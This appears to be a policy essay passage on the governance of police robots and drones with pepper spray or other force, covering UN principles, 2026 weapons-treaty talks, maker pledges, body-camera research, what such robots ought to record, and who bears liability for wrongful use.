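The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms distinguish lethal from non-lethal force. They allow police to shoot only in response to grave threats, and they encourage governments to develop non-lethal weapons so that officers less often need means that can kill or injure. But they also call on governments to evaluate such weapons carefully and control their use, so both supporters and opponents of robots with graduated force options can cite them. Later UN guidance on less-lethal weapons is more cautious, especially about force used from a distance. Neither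 document binds governments as a treaty does.

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

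Even a strong agreement would have done little to restrict police robots, because the convention covers armed conflict and a 2001 amendment explicitly excludes riots and similar disturbances. A government could accept a ban on autonomous weapons in war and still buy autonomous pepper-spray robots for its police.

Another treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, reverses the usual order of escalation in war. It forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, so a soldier may shoot an enemy but not tear-gas him. Police may still use a drone to tear-gas a crowd that they could not legally shoot, because the treaty permits tear gas for domestic riot control.

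### What companies promise

Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to weaponize their products. Ghost Robotics, which had shown a robot dog with a firearm, did not sign. Mintz notes that other sellers now offer robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs. The pledge carries no penalty, and makers have little control over what customers attach after the sale. Boston Dynamics testified in favor of the Massachusetts legislation in 2025. This makes commercial sense because a law would also bind competitors that never signed.

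The drone maker Skydio shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary restraint, since it needed nobody's permission to do so. In a 2026 podcast interview that worried the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Skydio's CEO, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to lead people to think it would stop the military from arming its drones.

Buyers sometimes restrain companies instead. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that firms had built special explosives for ending standoffs and rushed to put facial recognition on body cameras, but that police departments didn't want either.

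### Does supervision reduce force?

All the evidence on whether such rules work comes from human officers, and it is mixed. *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) compared American police agencies and found lower rates of death from police shootings where officers had to file a report whenever they pointed a gun at someone. The rule may not be the cause, since careful agencies may be more likely to adopt it and may also shoot less. New Jersey's police reforms, which included publishing data on the use of force, brought no consistent reduction in force.

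A robot could report every time it aimed at or threatened someone, without any effort from the operator. But if officers keep their guns down partly to avoid paperwork, automatic reports would remove that reason for restraint. The reports would then deter operators only if a supervisor read them and asked questions.

The results for body cameras conflict. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens’ Complaints Against the Police*, randomly assigned shifts in Rialto, California, and found about half as much force on shifts with cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, studied 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., about half of whom received cameras, and detected no effect on force or complaints. The Washington trial deserves more weight because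 it was much larger, though officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, which could have hidden some of the effect.

Officers' freedom to choose when to record may explain part of the conflict in the findings. Across several police forces, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) found that force fell by 37% where officers followed the recording rules and rose by 71% where they often decided for themselves when to record. The researchers did not assign that freedom at random, so calls that were already turning violent may have led officers to break the rules. Still, a robot can start recording automatically, and its owner has little reason to let the operator stop the recording.

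Outside reviewers have been most useful when they could get the records and somebody had to consider their findings. The inspector general in Maryland reconstructed the snack-bag incident almost minute by minute. The UN commission on Gaza gathered a great deal of evidence but got no answer from Israel. Axon's ethics board had access and expertise, but the company was free to ignore its advice. None of these cases measures how much force a review prevents.

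### What a robot should record

Someone investigating a wrongful use would ask fairly predictable questions, each of which needs its own record to answer. The table shows which of them could be answered from New York's equipment log and from the quarterly reports that H.5444 would require.

| Record | Question it answers | New York's log | Massachusetts report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, sound and sensor data from before the first warning | Was there a threat? | No | No |
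| Wording, language and loudness of each warning | Could the person understand it? | No | No |
| Seconds allowed after each warning, and distance to the exit | Could they have obeyed in time? | No | No |
| Step chosen, and what triggered it | Would a milder step have been enough? | No | Only the legal reason for the use |
| Who approved, what they saw and how long they took | Did anyone really check? | Names only | No |
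| When the person gave up, and when the force stopped | Did the robot step down? | No | No |
| Injuries and medical help | What harm did it do? | No | No |
| Software version and settings | Did the operator or the program make the mistake? | No | No |

The gaps are understandable because neither set of rules lets police use an armed robot on a person. Ordinary use-of-force reports would fill some of the gaps. But a city that allowed less-lethal robots couldn't simply copy either form.

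The third row is most likely to expose a bad force ladder. In the warehouse example, it would show that the timer gave people too little time to walk out.

New York's police do not store video, sound or sensor data from their robots, even when the robot could record it. This protects privacy when an unarmed robot goes into people's homes. If the robot could spray someone, though, the public would have to rely on the operator's memory and whatever nearby officers' cameras caught. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the recording whenever the robot warns, threatens or touches someone, and to delete the rest after a short period.

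### Counts that would reveal added use

To measure added use of force, an agency has to compare similar calls with and without the robot, ideally by assigning the robot to calls at random. It should count each call once, by the harshest force anyone used. The figures below are invented.

| Harshest force at the call | 1,000 calls without a drone | 1,000 calls with a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire | 10 | 8 |
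| Officers' hands, batons or Tasers | 40 | 30 |
| Drone's pepper spray | 0 | 30 |
| None | 950 | 932 |

The drone's log would show 30 sprays. The comparison adds that, on balance, two of them replaced gunfire, ten replaced other force by officers, and 18 came at calls that would otherwise have ended without force. In general,

D = (G₀ − G₁) + (H₀ − H₁) + (N₀ − N₁)

where D is the number of calls at which the drone's spray was the harshest force, G counts calls with gunfire, H counts calls with other force by officers, and N counts calls with no force. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the drone. An agency that keeps no record of calls that end peacefully can't calculate the last term, which is the added use.

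An increase in the use of force would also be detectable long before any reduction in deaths. At these rates, the rise in calls with force from 50 to 68 per 1,000 would be distinguishable from chance after about 1,300 calls of each kind, while the fall in gunfire from 10 to 8 per 1,000 would take about 17,000 of each kind. A city that judged its drones after one year might therefore see only the increase in force, so a fair trial would have to pool data from many cities.

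Some simpler counts help when no comparison is possible:

- **Sprays against past shootings.** If a department shot at five people a year before it bought drones and now sprays 60, and the danger hasn't changed, at least 55 of those sprays didn't replace gunfire.
- **Sprays on unarmed people.** Police do shoot unarmed people, but rarely, so few of these sprays can have replaced a shooting.
- **Requests that supervisors refuse.** If they never refuse, either the operators are unusually careful or nobody is checking.
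- **Time from warning to force.** If most sprays come just as the minimum waiting time runs out, the timer is probably setting the pace and not the person's behavior.

### Who answers for a wrongful use

If the operator of a city's remote-controlled robot sprays a man after seeing him raise his hands in surrender, the operator is to blame and could face discipline, prosecution or a lawsuit. In the United States, qualified immunity often blocks such lawsuits, which is partly why Isaacs and colleagues proposed a compensation scheme.

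If the operator followed a bad rule, the blame shifts to the agency. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), an American city has to pay if its own policy caused a violation of someone's rights, but not just because it employs the person who committed the violation. Cities can't claim qualified immunity. A force ladder in software is arguably an especially clear example of a policy, since the machine carries it out exactly. If a court accepted this argument, a deaf man sprayed by a city robot that escalates on a timer might have a stronger case against the city than one sprayed by an officer who misread him.

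The maker may be liable if the product was defective or came without adequate warnings, for example if the software labels phones as guns far more often than the company told its customers. Lawsuits against Omnilert in Tennessee and Maryland could help clarify how far that liability extends when people act on a machine's alert. The Maryland students sued everyone involved, which is sensible when each defendant can blame another.

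That problem is worst for supervised machines. The operator can say that the screen showed a 90% chance of a gun, the maker that a human approved the spray, and the agency that both followed its procedure. Recording what the operator saw, and for how long, would settle many of these disputes. If the agency gave its operators three seconds per alert, it should take most of the blame. An autonomous machine has no operator to blame, so the simplest solution would be to make the agency always pay the victim and let it recover the money from the maker if the software was at fault.

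H.5444 would also help victims by letting anyone harmed by a violation sue and recover lawyers' fees if they win. Because the bill bans nearly all armed robots, someone sprayed by a police robot would have to prove only that it happened, not that the force was unreasonable.

Private owners don't have the legal protections that police have, and American courts have ruled before on weapons they left to fire unattended. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The state's supreme court upheld his award of damages because owners may not use a device to inflict deadly force that they couldn't lawfully use in person. Pepper spray and paintballs are much milder, and owners may use reasonable force against trespassers, so a court could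 decide that an automatic paintball camera is more like barbed wire than a rigged shotgun. The camera would be harder to defend in court if the trespasser were a child looking for a ball.
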